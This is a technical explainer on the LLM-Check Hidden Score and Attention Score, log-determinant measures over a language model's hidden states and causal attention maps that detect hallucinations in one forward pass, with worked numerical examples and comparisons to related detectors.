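# Log-determinant scores over token hidden states and attention maps for detecting hallucinations in one forward pass

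## What a single-pass hallucination score reads from a language model

A hallucination is language model output that is false or that the given context does not support. It usually reads as fluently as correct output, so it is hard to spot without independent knowledge of the subject. A hallucination detector gives each piece of generated text a score that should tend to be higher when the text contains a hallucination. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti et al., NeurIPS 2024) introduced two such scores, the Hidden Score and the Attention Score, both computed from a language model's internal computations as it processes a finished text once. The Hidden Score is the length-averaged log-determinant of the matrix of inner products between token vectors, and the Attention Score is the same quantity for the attention matrix.

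The scores are meant to reduce the computing time needed to detect hallucinations. One established family of detectors puts the same question to the model many times and compares the answers, on the reasoning that well-learned facts recur while invented details vary. Generating the extra answers takes almost all of the time. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that samples ten answers per question and reports that computing the score itself takes 0.06 seconds. Sriramanan and colleagues timed several methods with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on a single graphics card. INSIDE took about 98 seconds per example and SelfCheckGPT, another detector that samples repeatedly, took about 76. The Attention Score took 0.22 seconds and the Hidden Score 2.72, both for all 32 layers of the model.

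Checking whether repeated answers agree also misses mistakes that a model makes every time, and Sriramanan and colleagues point out that models often repeat similar errors. They list alternatives, but a detector that looks facts up needs a large, reliable database, and a trained classifier needs labelled examples and a training run. They proposed running a model once over a single existing response and testing whether the by-products of that run separate true text from false.

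### One text through one layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2 splits the title "The Ballad of Big Al" into six tokens: The, Ball, ad, of, Big, Al. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one of the same length d. In the original transformer, the design that nearly all current language models follow, d was 512.

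A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that represents the token after that layer. The six tokens of the title have six hidden states at each layer, which form the columns of a matrix with d rows. The Hidden Score starts from this matrix.

Each layer changes the vectors through an attention component and a small feedforward network, adding the output of each to the incoming vector. The feedforward network handles every token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. Sriramanan and colleagues leave the feedforward network out of their scores for that reason.

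Attention runs in several heads, which are parallel copies of one computation with different learned weights. Each head derives three shorter vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of each token it may draw on, and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced this formula along with the transformer, which originally had eight heads per layer. The softmax function converts the scaled inner products into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total.

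If the third token, "ad", has comparison scores of 1, 0 and 2 with "The", "Ball" and itself, the exponentials of those scores are 2.72, 1 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The head multiplies the three value vectors by these weights and adds the results. The layer then combines the sums from all its heads into the attention component's contribution to the hidden state of "ad".

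The causal mask excludes the later tokens "of", "Big" and "Al", because a model that generates text from left to right must not draw on words that do not exist yet. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on explanations in vision-language tasks, describes how the head sets the comparison with every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns it into a weight of exactly zero. The full row of weights for "ad" is thus 0.24, 0.09, 0.67, 0, 0, 0.

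Six such rows, one per token, form the head's causal attention matrix. For a text of m tokens, the matrix has m rows and m columns. Each row sums to 1, and every entry above the diagonal is zero. The diagonal entry a_jj is token j's attention weight on itself, called its self-attention weight (0.67 for "ad"). A layer produces one such matrix per head, and the Attention Score is computed from these matrices.

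### Teacher forcing

To generate text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and runs again, so a 300-token response takes 300 steps. With teacher forcing, the model is given an existing text and computes its internal states at every position without picking any tokens. The causal mask ensures that the states at position j depend only on tokens 1 to j. Since these tokens are all known, the model can process every position in a single forward pass, and the states are the same as if it had generated the tokens one at a time.

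The model that supplies the hidden states and attention maps need not be the one that wrote the text. Users of GPT-4 cannot inspect its hidden states, but they can copy its answer and run Llama-2 over it. Sriramanan and colleagues call this the black-box setting; in the white-box setting, the model that wrote the text also supplies the internal states. Black-box scores describe how the substitute model processes the text and contain no direct information about the model that wrote it.

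In both settings, the input is the prompt followed by the response, with special tokens marking the boundary between them. Any reference documents go into the prompt. The number m therefore counts the tokens of the whole sequence, although the goal is to evaluate only the response. The same forward pass also gives the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. LLM-Check uses these probabilities to compute several other scores, including perplexity, which is high when the model assigned the text a low probability.

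### The hypothesis behind the scores

A model that answers a question falsely will often answer it correctly on another try, so its training must have left some trace of the right answer. In their conference slides, Sriramanan and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the way models generate text, because "once a token is sampled, it's fixed", and the model goes on to produce whatever is likely to follow it, even if the token was a poor choice. From this they infer that a model is sensitive to false statements in a text, even when it only processes the text under teacher forcing. They expect this sensitivity to produce measurable differences in the hidden states and attention matrices.

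The presence of true answers among the samples is a fact about output probabilities. It does not by itself establish that false text shifts the hidden states consistently, still less that it raises their log-determinant. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that, without reference documents, they tacitly assume the model's training data covered the topic reasonably well. Using a substitute model makes this assumption more demanding, because the substitute's training data must also have covered the topic. If Llama-2's training data lacked the relevant fact, there is no obvious reason for its internal states to differ between a true and a false version of GPT-4's sentence. The hypothesis is plausible enough to test, but only measurements on labelled text can settle it.

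### Determinants and their logarithms

Hidden states and attention matrices contain far too many numbers to compare directly, so LLM-Check condenses each matrix into one number using its determinant. A matrix with m rows and m columns transforms m-dimensional space, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which it multiplies volumes. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) stretches a square of area 1 into a rectangle of area 6, so its determinant is 6. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) flattens the same square onto a line, which has no area, so its determinant is 0.

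The second matrix collapses the square because its two columns point in the same direction. A matrix's determinant is close to zero when its columns are nearly redundant and large when they are long and point in different directions. The determinant also equals the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors whose direction it does not change. This is why Sriramanan and colleagues present their method as an eigenvalue analysis.

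With several hundred tokens, the determinant can become too small for a computer to represent. Five hundred factors of 0.01 multiply to 10 to the power of −1000, but standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much below 10 to the power of −324. A computer would round the product to zero, and would do the same for a text whose determinant was a billion times larger. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, here 500 times ln 0.01, or about −2,303, and preserves the order of texts because a larger determinant always has a larger logarithm. Sriramanan and colleagues then divide by the number of tokens to remove the explicit dependence on length, which gives an average logarithm of −4.6 per token in this example. Without the division, a text of 1,000 tokens with the same typical factor would score −4,605.

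INSIDE (Chen et al.) also uses a log-determinant, but computes it across ten sampled answers to the same question. It represents each answer by one vector and takes the log-determinant of the vectors' ten-by-ten covariance matrix. This value increases as the answers differ more in meaning. INSIDE therefore scores a set of answers, whereas the Hidden Score and the Attention Score each score one given text.

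### Thresholds, AUROC and false alarms

Neither of the LLM-Check scores is a probability. The Hidden Score can be any real number and the Attention Score can be any number up to zero, so interpreting a score of −5.9 requires knowing what scores true and false texts usually receive. The detector flags a text as hallucinated if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Choosing that threshold requires labelled examples, and a threshold that works for one model or layer may not work for another because their scores are on different scales.

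In INSIDE, Chen and colleagues set their threshold at −1.74, the value that gave the best balance between hallucinations caught and false alarms. In one of their examples, the model was asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups, and it named the Detroit Red Wings in every sample. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens, but the score was −2.63, well below the threshold, so the error went undetected. A question that the model answered correctly in every sample also scored −2.63. The scores also depend on the base of the logarithm. The eigenvalues printed for the Red Wings case give −2.63 with base 10, but would give about −6.05 with natural logarithms.

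Since choosing a threshold is a separate problem, researchers usually report how well a score orders texts. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three hallucinated texts score −5.0, −5.4 and −6.1, and three correct ones score −5.6, −6.0 and −6.3. The first two hallucinated texts score higher than all three correct texts, and the third scores higher than only the last. The hallucinated text therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.78. A score unrelated to hallucination would have an AUROC near 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means correct texts tend to score higher. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of correct texts wrongly flagged as the threshold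 moves. This area equals the pairwise probability.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use because they flag half of all correct answers. The true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate matters more in practice. If 5 of 100 correct texts and 15 of 100 hallucinated texts score above the threshold, this rate is 15%.

AUROC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate can give quite different impressions of the same detector. FAVA-Annotation is a benchmark of human-annotated passages in which any error makes the whole passage count as hallucinated. On this benchmark, the Attention Score from one layer of Llama-2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.72 but detected only 15% of hallucinated passages at a 5% false positive rate. The benchmark has equal numbers of hallucinated and correct passages, while many applications do not have such a balance. If one answer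 in ten contained a hallucination, 1,000 answers would include 100 hallucinated ones and 900 correct ones. At the same rates, the detector would catch 15 hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 45 correct ones, so three out of every four warnings would be false.

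## The Hidden Score: the volume spanned by the token vectors

Let H be the matrix whose m columns are the hidden states of a text's tokens at one layer, each with d entries. Only square matrices have determinants, so Sriramanan and colleagues multiply the transpose of H by H, which gives a matrix G with m rows and m columns. The entry of G in row i and column j is the inner product of the hidden states of tokens i and j, and each diagonal entry is the squared length of one hidden state. They call G a covariance matrix, although statisticians normally subtract a mean before computing a covariance. The usual name for a matrix of plain inner products is a Gram matrix, so G is the token Gram matrix. The score is the natural logarithm of its determinant, divided by the number of tokens:

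Hidden Score = (1/m) ln det G, where G = HᵀH

Two vectors drawn from the same point form two sides of a parallelogram, and three form the edges of a slanted box. In general, m vectors span an m-dimensional parallelepiped, and the determinant of their Gram matrix G is the square of its volume. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) therefore interprets the Hidden Score as a log-volume. The paper associates hallucinations with larger volumes, which mean that the token vectors are more spread out.

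### Singular values and eigenvalues

Sriramanan and colleagues write the score in terms of the singular values of H. The vectors of length 1 form a sphere. H maps this sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values σ_1 to σ_m are half the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes.

The singular values of H are closely related to the eigenvalues of G. If v is an eigenvector of G with length 1 and eigenvalue λ, then vᵀGv equals λ. Because G is HᵀH, vᵀGv is also the squared length of Hv. H therefore stretches v by the square root of λ, and each eigenvalue of G is the square of a singular value of H. Since the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues,

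Hidden Score = (1/m) Σ ln λ_i = (2/m) Σ ln σ_i

The score is thus the average log eigenvalue of the token Gram matrix. For example, if a text has two tokens whose hidden states have length 1 and an angle between them with cosine 0.9, the Gram matrix has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and its determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The logarithm of 0.19 is −1.66, and dividing by two tokens gives a Hidden Score of −0.83. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and their logarithms, 0.64 and −2.30, have the same average. The score would be 0 if the two vectors were perpendicular and −1.96 if the cosine were 0.99.

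*CLAWS* (2025), which uses the Hidden Score as a baseline for separating hallucinated, creative and typical solutions, prints the formula without the factor of 2, as the average of ln σ_i. By that formula, the two-token text would score −0.42. Halving every score does not change their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen with one formula does not work with the other.

### What each token adds

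The determinant of G also splits into one factor per token. The volume of a box is the area of its base times its height, and the height is the distance from the last edge's endpoint to the base. The same holds when the box is built up one vector at a time. The first token contributes the length of its vector. Each later token contributes the distance from its vector to the span of the earlier ones, which is the set of all vectors that scaling and adding the earlier vectors can produce. If r_j is this distance for token j, and r_1 is the length of the first vector, then

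Hidden Score = (1/m) Σ ln r_j²

Two standard procedures compute these distances. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation subtracts from each vector the part that lies in the span of the earlier vectors, leaving a remainder of length r_j. Cholesky factorisation writes G as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with positive diagonal entries. These entries are r_1 to r_m, so the determinant of G is the square of their product.

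Suppose three tokens have the hidden states (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1).

| Hidden state | Part in the span of earlier vectors | Squared distance r_j² | ln r_j² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | none | 4 | 1.39 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0.1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The determinant is 4 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.04. Its logarithm is −3.22, and dividing by 3 gives a score of −1.07. The score is low mainly because the third token almost repeats the second. If it repeated the second exactly, its distance would be zero, and both the logarithm and the score of the whole text would be minus infinity, however different the other tokens were.

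The total does not depend on the order of the tokens, but the individual contributions do. In reverse order, the squared distances are 2.01 for (1, 1, 0.1), 0.00995 for (1, 1, 0) and 2 for (2, 0, 0). Their product is still 0.04, but the large negative term now belongs to (1, 1, 0). Reading order is the natural choice for a causal model, because later text does not change the hidden states of earlier tokens, so each token's contribution stays fixed as the text grows. Since H includes the prompt, a response token's contribution depends only on the part of its vector outside the span of the prompt's vectors and the earlier response vectors.

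This form shows that the score can detect a false statement only if the statement contains tokens whose vectors are longer, or lie further outside the span of the preceding vectors, than those in the true version. A wrong name might produce such vectors if it fits poorly with the preceding text. A surprising but true detail might also produce them, and a false statement made of familiar phrases might not.

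Sriramanan and colleagues justify the score by arguing that eigenvalues and singular values capture the interaction between token representations, but this doesn't explain why a hallucination should raise the score rather than lower it. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a closely related score the opposite way, treating high values as a sign of complete and reliable internal representations and low values as a possible sign of hallucination. Both interpretations seem reasonable, and the formula alone doesn't show which is correct.

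### Vector length and direction

A set of vectors can span a large volume because the vectors are long or because they point in different directions. Hadamard's inequality separates the two effects. It states that the determinant of G is at most the product of the squared lengths of the vectors, with equality only when all the vectors are perpendicular (or one of them is zero). Dividing each vector by its length turns G into a matrix C of cosines, and the score becomes a sum of two parts:

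Hidden Score = (1/m) Σ ln ‖h_j‖² + (1/m) ln det C

Here ‖h_j‖ is the length of token j's hidden state. The first part depends only on these lengths, and the second part, which is never positive, depends only on the angles between the vectors. In the three-token example, the squared lengths are 4, 2 and 2.01, and their product is 16.08. The lengths alone would give a score of 0.93, and the angles lower it by 2.00 to −1.07.

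Multiplying all the vectors by a factor c multiplies every squared distance by c², so the score rises by 2 ln c. Doubling every vector in the example raises the score by 1.39, from −1.07 to 0.31, without changing any angle. If hidden states at one layer are typically twice as long as at another, scores at that layer will be 1.39 higher for the same angles. This does not affect comparisons between texts at the same layer unless the texts differ in vector length, in which case a high score may reflect longer vectors rather than more varied directions. The formula of Sriramanan and colleagues does not scale the vectors to a common length, so it always mixes the two effects.

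*D-Score* (2026) proposes a single-pass measure that ignores overall vector length. This measure, a relative numerical rank, counts the singular values of H that are large enough compared with the largest one. The three vectors in the example have singular values 2.61, 1.08 and 0.07. With a cutoff of one tenth of the largest value, the count is 2. Making the third vector equal to the second reduces the smallest singular value to zero and leaves the count at 2, but the Hidden Score falls from −1.07 to minus infinity. The Hidden Score thus depends heavily on directions in which the token vectors barely vary, which a relative rank discards.

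### When the determinant is zero

A space of d dimensions contains at most d independent directions. If a text has m tokens and m is greater than d, at least one token vector lies in the span of the others, so the box has zero volume. The matrix G then has at least m − d zero eigenvalues, so its determinant is zero and the log-determinant is minus infinity. In Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096, so every text of 4,097 tokens or more would score minus infinity, whether true or false. Meta designed Llama-2 for inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, which just avoids the problem. Llama 3.1-8B, the model that Yeats and colleagues used, has the same d but accepts inputs of about 128,000 tokens.

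Shorter texts can also have a determinant of zero. Before its first layer, Llama-2 represents every occurrence of a token by the same vector, so a text that repeats a token would score minus infinity there. Attention then mixes different context into each occurrence, so the vectors normally differ from the first layer onwards. They may still be close to the span of the other vectors, which makes some eigenvalues very small.

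Small eigenvalues have a large effect on the score because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. The Gram matrix in the three-token example has eigenvalues of 6.83, 1.17 and 0.005, with logarithms of 1.92, 0.16 and −5.30. The smallest eigenvalue makes up less than a thousandth of the eigenvalues' sum but contributes the largest term in magnitude to the score.

Rounding errors are also largest, in relative terms, for the smallest eigenvalues. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if the largest eigenvalue of G is 1,000,000, errors of roughly 0.06 can hide any eigenvalue smaller than that. Computing the singular values of H directly is more accurate because the largest would be 1,000, with errors of roughly 0.00006, so much smaller directions can be distinguished from noise. An eigenvalue that should be exactly zero may still come out as a tiny positive number,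 in which case rounding error determines its logarithm.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε to every diagonal entry of G. This raises each eigenvalue by ε, so none can be smaller than ε. Large eigenvalues hardly change, while those far below ε all have logarithms close to ln ε after the shift. With ε = 0.001, an eigenvalue of zero contributes −6.91 instead of minus infinity. The table shows the effect on the three-token example and on the version where the third vector repeats the second.

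| Constant ε | Score with third vector (1, 1, 0.1) | Score with third vector (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.07 | minus infinity |
| 0.001 | −1.01 | −1.61 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A small constant makes the score finite and still distinguishes the two cases, but a constant of 1 almost erases the difference. How small the constant must be depends on the lengths of the vectors. With the constant, scaling the vectors by c no longer raises the score by exactly 2 ln c.

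For texts longer than d tokens, the choice of the constant ε can shift the score considerably. A text of 5,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions would have at least 904 eigenvalues of zero. These would lower the average by 1.25 with ε = 0.001 and by 2.50 with ε = 0.000001. The text affects these amounts only through its length.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore* uses such a constant. The code implements EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in INSIDE to compare several sampled answers. It adds 0.001 to the diagonal, computes the eigenvalues and averages their logarithms. If rounding still leaves any eigenvalue zero or negative, the code replaces it with 10⁻¹⁰.

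When all ten sampled answers have the same vector, nine of the ten eigenvalues equal the constant. This would explain why Chen and colleagues obtained a score of −2.63 for both the wrong but unanimous answer about the Stanley Cup and a correct unanimous answer. Nine base-10 logarithms equal to −3 and one equal to 0.7 average −2.63. The constant therefore largely determines the lowest possible EigenScore.

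Sriramanan and colleagues do not include such a constant in their printed formula for the Hidden Score or list one in their experimental settings. As printed, the formula gives minus infinity whenever G has an eigenvalue of zero.

### Centring and the choice of layer

Chen and colleagues centre their vectors before taking inner products, but the Hidden Score as printed does not. Sriramanan and colleagues report that using a centred covariance matrix like the one in INSIDE made no noticeable difference to the Hidden Score. However, centring can mean two different operations, with very different effects on the determinant.

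The first operation subtracts the average of a vector's d coordinates from each coordinate, so (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). LM-Polygraph implements EigenScore this way. The centred coordinates of each vector sum to zero, which removes one of the d dimensions. Losing one dimension in 4,096 would usually matter little, which fits the finding of no noticeable difference. In the three-token example, however, the determinant would always be zero, because the three vectors would lie in the remaining two dimensions.

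Centring across tokens instead subtracts the average token vector from every token vector. The m centred vectors then add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others, and the determinant of their Gram matrix is zero for every text. With two tokens, for example, the centred vectors point in opposite directions and span no area. Because the score uses the logarithm of the determinant, it is finite only if a constant ε is added to the diagonal. With ε = 0.001, the term for the zero eigenvalue would lower the score of a 300-token text by only about 0.02, but centring also removes whatever direction all the tokens share.

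Later descriptions of the method do not always specify which version they use. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* follows LLM-Check but computes a centred covariance matrix for each layer and averages the logarithms of its singular values, without specifying the axis of centring. The singular values of a covariance matrix equal its eigenvalues, so this average needs no factor of 2. Reproducing a reported score requires the formula, the axis of centring and any constant added to the diagonal. For the experiments by Sriramanan and colleagues, readers can check the axis and the constant in the released code.

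The layer must also be chosen. Sriramanan and colleagues computed the score at every layer and reported the best result for each model. On FAVA-Annotation, the best layer was 20 for Llama-2-7B and 15 for both Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Detection varied little between layers, and they recommend one near the middle, such as layer 20 of 32. Choosing the best layer on the evaluation examples makes the result somewhat optimistic, though less so when the layers perform similarly. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* avoids this problem by choosing the layer and its threshold on a separate validation set.

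### Matrix entropy

Yeats and colleagues compare the Hidden Score with matrix entropy, another measure of how spread out the token vectors are. Earlier work had used it to study the information content of language models' layers, but not specifically to detect hallucinations. Matrix entropy starts from the same eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_m of the token Gram matrix and divides each by their sum. The resulting shares q_1 to q_m add up to 1, like probabilities, and the measure is their Shannon entropy:

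Matrix entropy = −Σ q_i ln q_i, where q_i = λ_i / (λ_1 + … + λ_m)

Matrix entropy is 0 when all the token vectors lie along one line and reaches its maximum, ln m, when all the eigenvalues are equal. Multiplying every vector by the same factor does not change each eigenvalue's share of the total, q, so matrix entropy does not depend on the vectors' overall length. An eigenvalue close to zero contributes almost nothing, because q ln q approaches zero as q does, and matrix entropy therefore needs no constant on the diagonal. In the three-token example, replacing (1, 1, 0.1) with (1, 1, 0) lowers it only from 0.422 to 0.416.

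The two measures can rank the same pair of texts in opposite orders, even when all the vectors have length 1. Suppose text A has three token vectors, and the cosine between each pair is 0.8. Text B also has three, but two of them are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, and the third is perpendicular to both.

| | Eigenvalues | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.75 | 0.49 |
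| Text B | 1.99, 1, 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.66 |

The Hidden Score is higher for text A because each of its tokens adds a moderately new direction and none is nearly redundant. Matrix entropy is higher for text B because two directions hold large shares of the total, while a single direction dominates text A. A detector that flags the more spread-out text would therefore flag A if it used the Hidden Score and B if it used matrix entropy.

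The two measures also disagree outside constructed examples. Yeats and colleagues found that they moved in opposite directions on responses that repeated themselves with inconsistent answers. Calling a hallucination's hidden states "diffuse" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified. The Hidden Score is mainly sensitive to near-redundancy among the token vectors and to their length, while matrix entropy is mainly sensitive to how evenly the largest directions share the total.

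### Running time

The Hidden Score takes 2.72 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, or about 0.085 seconds per layer, roughly twelve times as long as the Attention Score. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the difference to the singular value decomposition, which finds the singular values of H.

Forming the token Gram matrix takes about d × m² multiplications, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the work. For 500 tokens in Llama-2-7B, this is about one billion multiplications per layer. The singular value decomposition takes more operations, but their number grows at a similar rate while m is well below d.

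The score can be computed without the individual singular values. A Cholesky factorisation of G gives the determinant with less work, but forming G first makes the smallest directions harder to separate from rounding error. A QR factorisation avoids this by working on H directly. It writes H as a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors times a triangular matrix, whose diagonal entries are the distances r_1 to r_m, apart from their signs. It also takes less computation than a singular value decomposition and gives each token's contribution as well as the total. Using a single layer, in line with the recommendation of layer 20, would save most of the remaining time.

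## The Attention Score: why a causal attention matrix reduces to its diagonal

The Attention Score is built from the log-determinant of each head's causal attention matrix A, which is already square and needs no conversion to a Gram matrix. Its entry a_jk is the weight that token j puts on token k. For one head, the score is

(1/m) ln det A = (1/m) Σ ln a_jj

Under the causal mask, the determinant of the attention matrix depends only on the m self-attention weights on its diagonal, whereas a matrix's determinant usually depends on all its entries.

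### From the causal mask to the diagonal

Because the mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero, A is lower triangular.

Expansion along the first row gives the determinant of any square matrix. It multiplies each entry of the row by the determinant of the smaller matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then adds the products with alternating signs. The first row of a causal attention matrix is (a_11, 0, …, 0), so all the products except one are zero:

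det A = a_11 × det A′

A′ is the matrix A without its first row and first column. It is also lower triangular, and its first row is (a_22, 0, …, 0). Expanding A′ in the same way takes out the factor a_22 and leaves a matrix that is smaller by another row and column. Repeating this until no rows are left gives

det A = a_11 × a_22 × … × a_mm

The logarithm of this product is the sum of ln a_11 to ln a_mm.

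Suppose a text of three tokens has an attention matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Because the only nonzero entry in the first row is the leading 1, deleting the first row and column doesn't change the determinant. The remaining rows, (0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0.2), have determinant 0.4 × 0.2 − 0 × 0.3 = 0.08. Its logarithm is −2.53, or −0.84 when divided by the three tokens. The logarithms of the diagonal entries 1, 0.4 and 0.2 also add up to 0 − 0.92 − 1.61 = −2.53. If the third row were (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the determinant would still be 0.08, because the weights below the diagonal slant the box formed by the rows without changing its volume.

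The score adds the logarithms of the self-attention weights, not the weights themselves. The plain sum of the diagonal entries is the trace of the matrix, which behaves quite differently:

| Self-attention weights | Trace | Determinant | Mean logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.08 | −0.84 |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.09 | −0.80 |
| 1, 0.55, 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.0275 | −1.20 |

Halving a weight lowers the sum of logarithms by 0.69, whether the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.008 to 0.004. The trace falls by 0.4 in the first case and by 0.004 in the second. The Attention Score is therefore far more sensitive than the trace to tokens with very little weight on themselves.

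The first token contributes zero, because it can only attend to itself, so its weight is 1 and ln 1 = 0. Every other term is at most zero, since no weight exceeds 1. In exact arithmetic these terms are negative, because the softmax gives some positive weight to every visible token.

Raising e to the power of the mean logarithm gives the geometric mean of the self-attention weights. Sriramanan and colleagues report mean scores of about −5 on three parts of FAVA-Annotation, or a typical self-attention weight of about 0.007. They also list the logarithms for individual tokens in one text, averaged over the heads of a middle layer of Llama-2-7B. For the six tokens of "The Ballad of Big Al", the values range from −4.99 to −6.72. The value for "The" is −4.99 rather than zero because a prompt comes before the title.

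Sriramanan and colleagues derive the same formula through eigenvalues. The matrix A − λI, where I is the identity matrix, is also lower triangular, so its determinant is the product of the terms a_jj − λ. This product is zero exactly when λ equals one of the self-attention weights a_jj, so these weights are the eigenvalues of A.

They add that eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are orthogonal, and give this as a reason to examine only the eigenvalues. This holds for symmetric matrices such as the token Gram matrix, but a causal attention matrix isn't symmetric. In the three-token example, (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and (0, 0, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.2. Their inner product is 1, so they aren't orthogonal. The formula for the score is still correct, because the determinant doesn't depend on the eigenvectors being orthogonal.

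The same shortcut works for other matrices derived from causal attention. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak et al., 2025) subtracts the attention matrix from a diagonal matrix of the average attention each token receives. The result, called a graph Laplacian, is also lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries.

The reduction fails for models that attend in both directions, such as BERT. If two tokens each put a weight of 0.5 on both tokens, the product of the diagonal entries is 0.25, but the determinant is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If each puts 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the other, the determinant is 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.60, which has no real logarithm. One could still average the logarithms of the diagonal entries for such a model, but the result would not be a log-determinant.

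### A token's own score and the log-sum-exp of its row

Let s_jk be the scaled inner product of token j's query and token k's key. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

ln a_jj = s_jj − LSE_j, where LSE_j = ln Σ exp(s_jk), summed over k = 1 to j

LSE stands for log-sum-exp. In the example from the introduction to attention, the token "ad" had comparison scores of 1, 0 and 2 with "The", "Ball" and itself. The exponentials of these scores add up to 11.11, whose logarithm is 2.41. Subtracting 2.41 from the token's own score of 2 gives −0.41, which is the logarithm of its self-attention weight of 0.67.

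The own score s_jj measures how well the token's query matches its own key. LSE_j measures the combined strength of all the matches in the row, including this one. It behaves like a softened maximum, because it is at least the largest score in the row and at most ln j above it. For "ad", the largest score is 2 and ln 3 is 1.10, so LSE_j lies between 2 and 3.10.

A self-attention weight can fall because the token matches itself less well or because it matches an earlier token better. Lowering the score of "ad" with itself from 2 to 1 changes the logarithm of its weight from −0.41 to −0.86. Raising its score with "The" from 1 to 2.2 instead has almost the same effect. Adding the same amount to every score in the row has no effect, because the token's score with itself and the log-sum-exp both rise by that amount.

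The size of these effects depends on the current weights. A small rise in token j's pre-softmax score with itself raises ln a_jj by 1 − a_jj times as much, which is almost the whole rise at a typical self-attention weight of 0.007. A small rise in its score with an earlier token k lowers ln a_jj by a_jk times as much, so the effect is large if token k already receives half of the attention and very small if it receives a thousandth. The other weights in the row affect the Attention Score only by changing how much weight is left for the token itself.

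### Averaging over tokens and heads

A layer with n heads has n attention matrices and therefore n log-determinants. Sriramanan and colleagues divide each one by the number of tokens and then aggregate the results over the heads, without printing a formula for the aggregation. Yeats and colleagues write it as an average:

Attention Score = (1/(mn)) Σ_i Σ_j ln a_jj⁽ⁱ⁾

The index i runs over the n heads and j over the m tokens. Binkowski and colleagues describe the original score as a sum over heads. At a given layer, summing multiplies every score and the threshold by n but leaves the AUROC unchanged. With the 32 heads of a Llama-2-7B layer, an average of −5 corresponds to a sum of −160. Sriramanan and colleagues report mean scores of about −5. These fit an average, since the logarithms they print for individual tokens are already averaged over heads and are mostly between −5 and −7.

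Averaging the logarithms over heads gives a different result from averaging the attention matrices first. If one head gives a token a self-attention weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.005, the average of the logarithms is −3.00, but the logarithm of the average weight is −1.38. Code that stores only a head-averaged attention map therefore can't reproduce the Attention Score, and the averaging hides heads with very small self-attention weights.

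Binkowski and colleagues also test a variant, known in the literature as AttnLogDet, that passes each head's log-determinant to a trained classifier instead of aggregating the heads. The classifier can learn a different weight for each head, including a negative one. Unlike the original score, this variant needs labelled examples.

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* defines the score as the average logarithm of the self-attention weights, without mentioning a determinant. It treats high values as a sign of coherent reasoning rather than hallucination.

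### Computing the diagonal without storing the matrix

Given the attention weights, the score needs only one logarithm per token in each head. A standard method for computing the determinant of a general m × m matrix takes about m³/3 multiplications, or about 42 million for 500 tokens. Skipping this work helps explain the 0.22 seconds per example that Sriramanan and colleagues measured.

Storing the attention matrices becomes the main use of memory for long texts, because their size grows with the square of the number of tokens. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) puts the matrices of a single 32-head layer at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and 64 gigabytes for 32,000. The Attention Score uses only one weight from each row of these matrices.

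Current models usually compute attention with FlashAttention, which works in small blocks to avoid storing the full attention matrices. For each row, it keeps the largest comparison score so far, the sum of the exponentials of the scores after subtracting that largest score, and a partial output. When a later block contains a larger score, the algorithm rescales the sum and the partial output.

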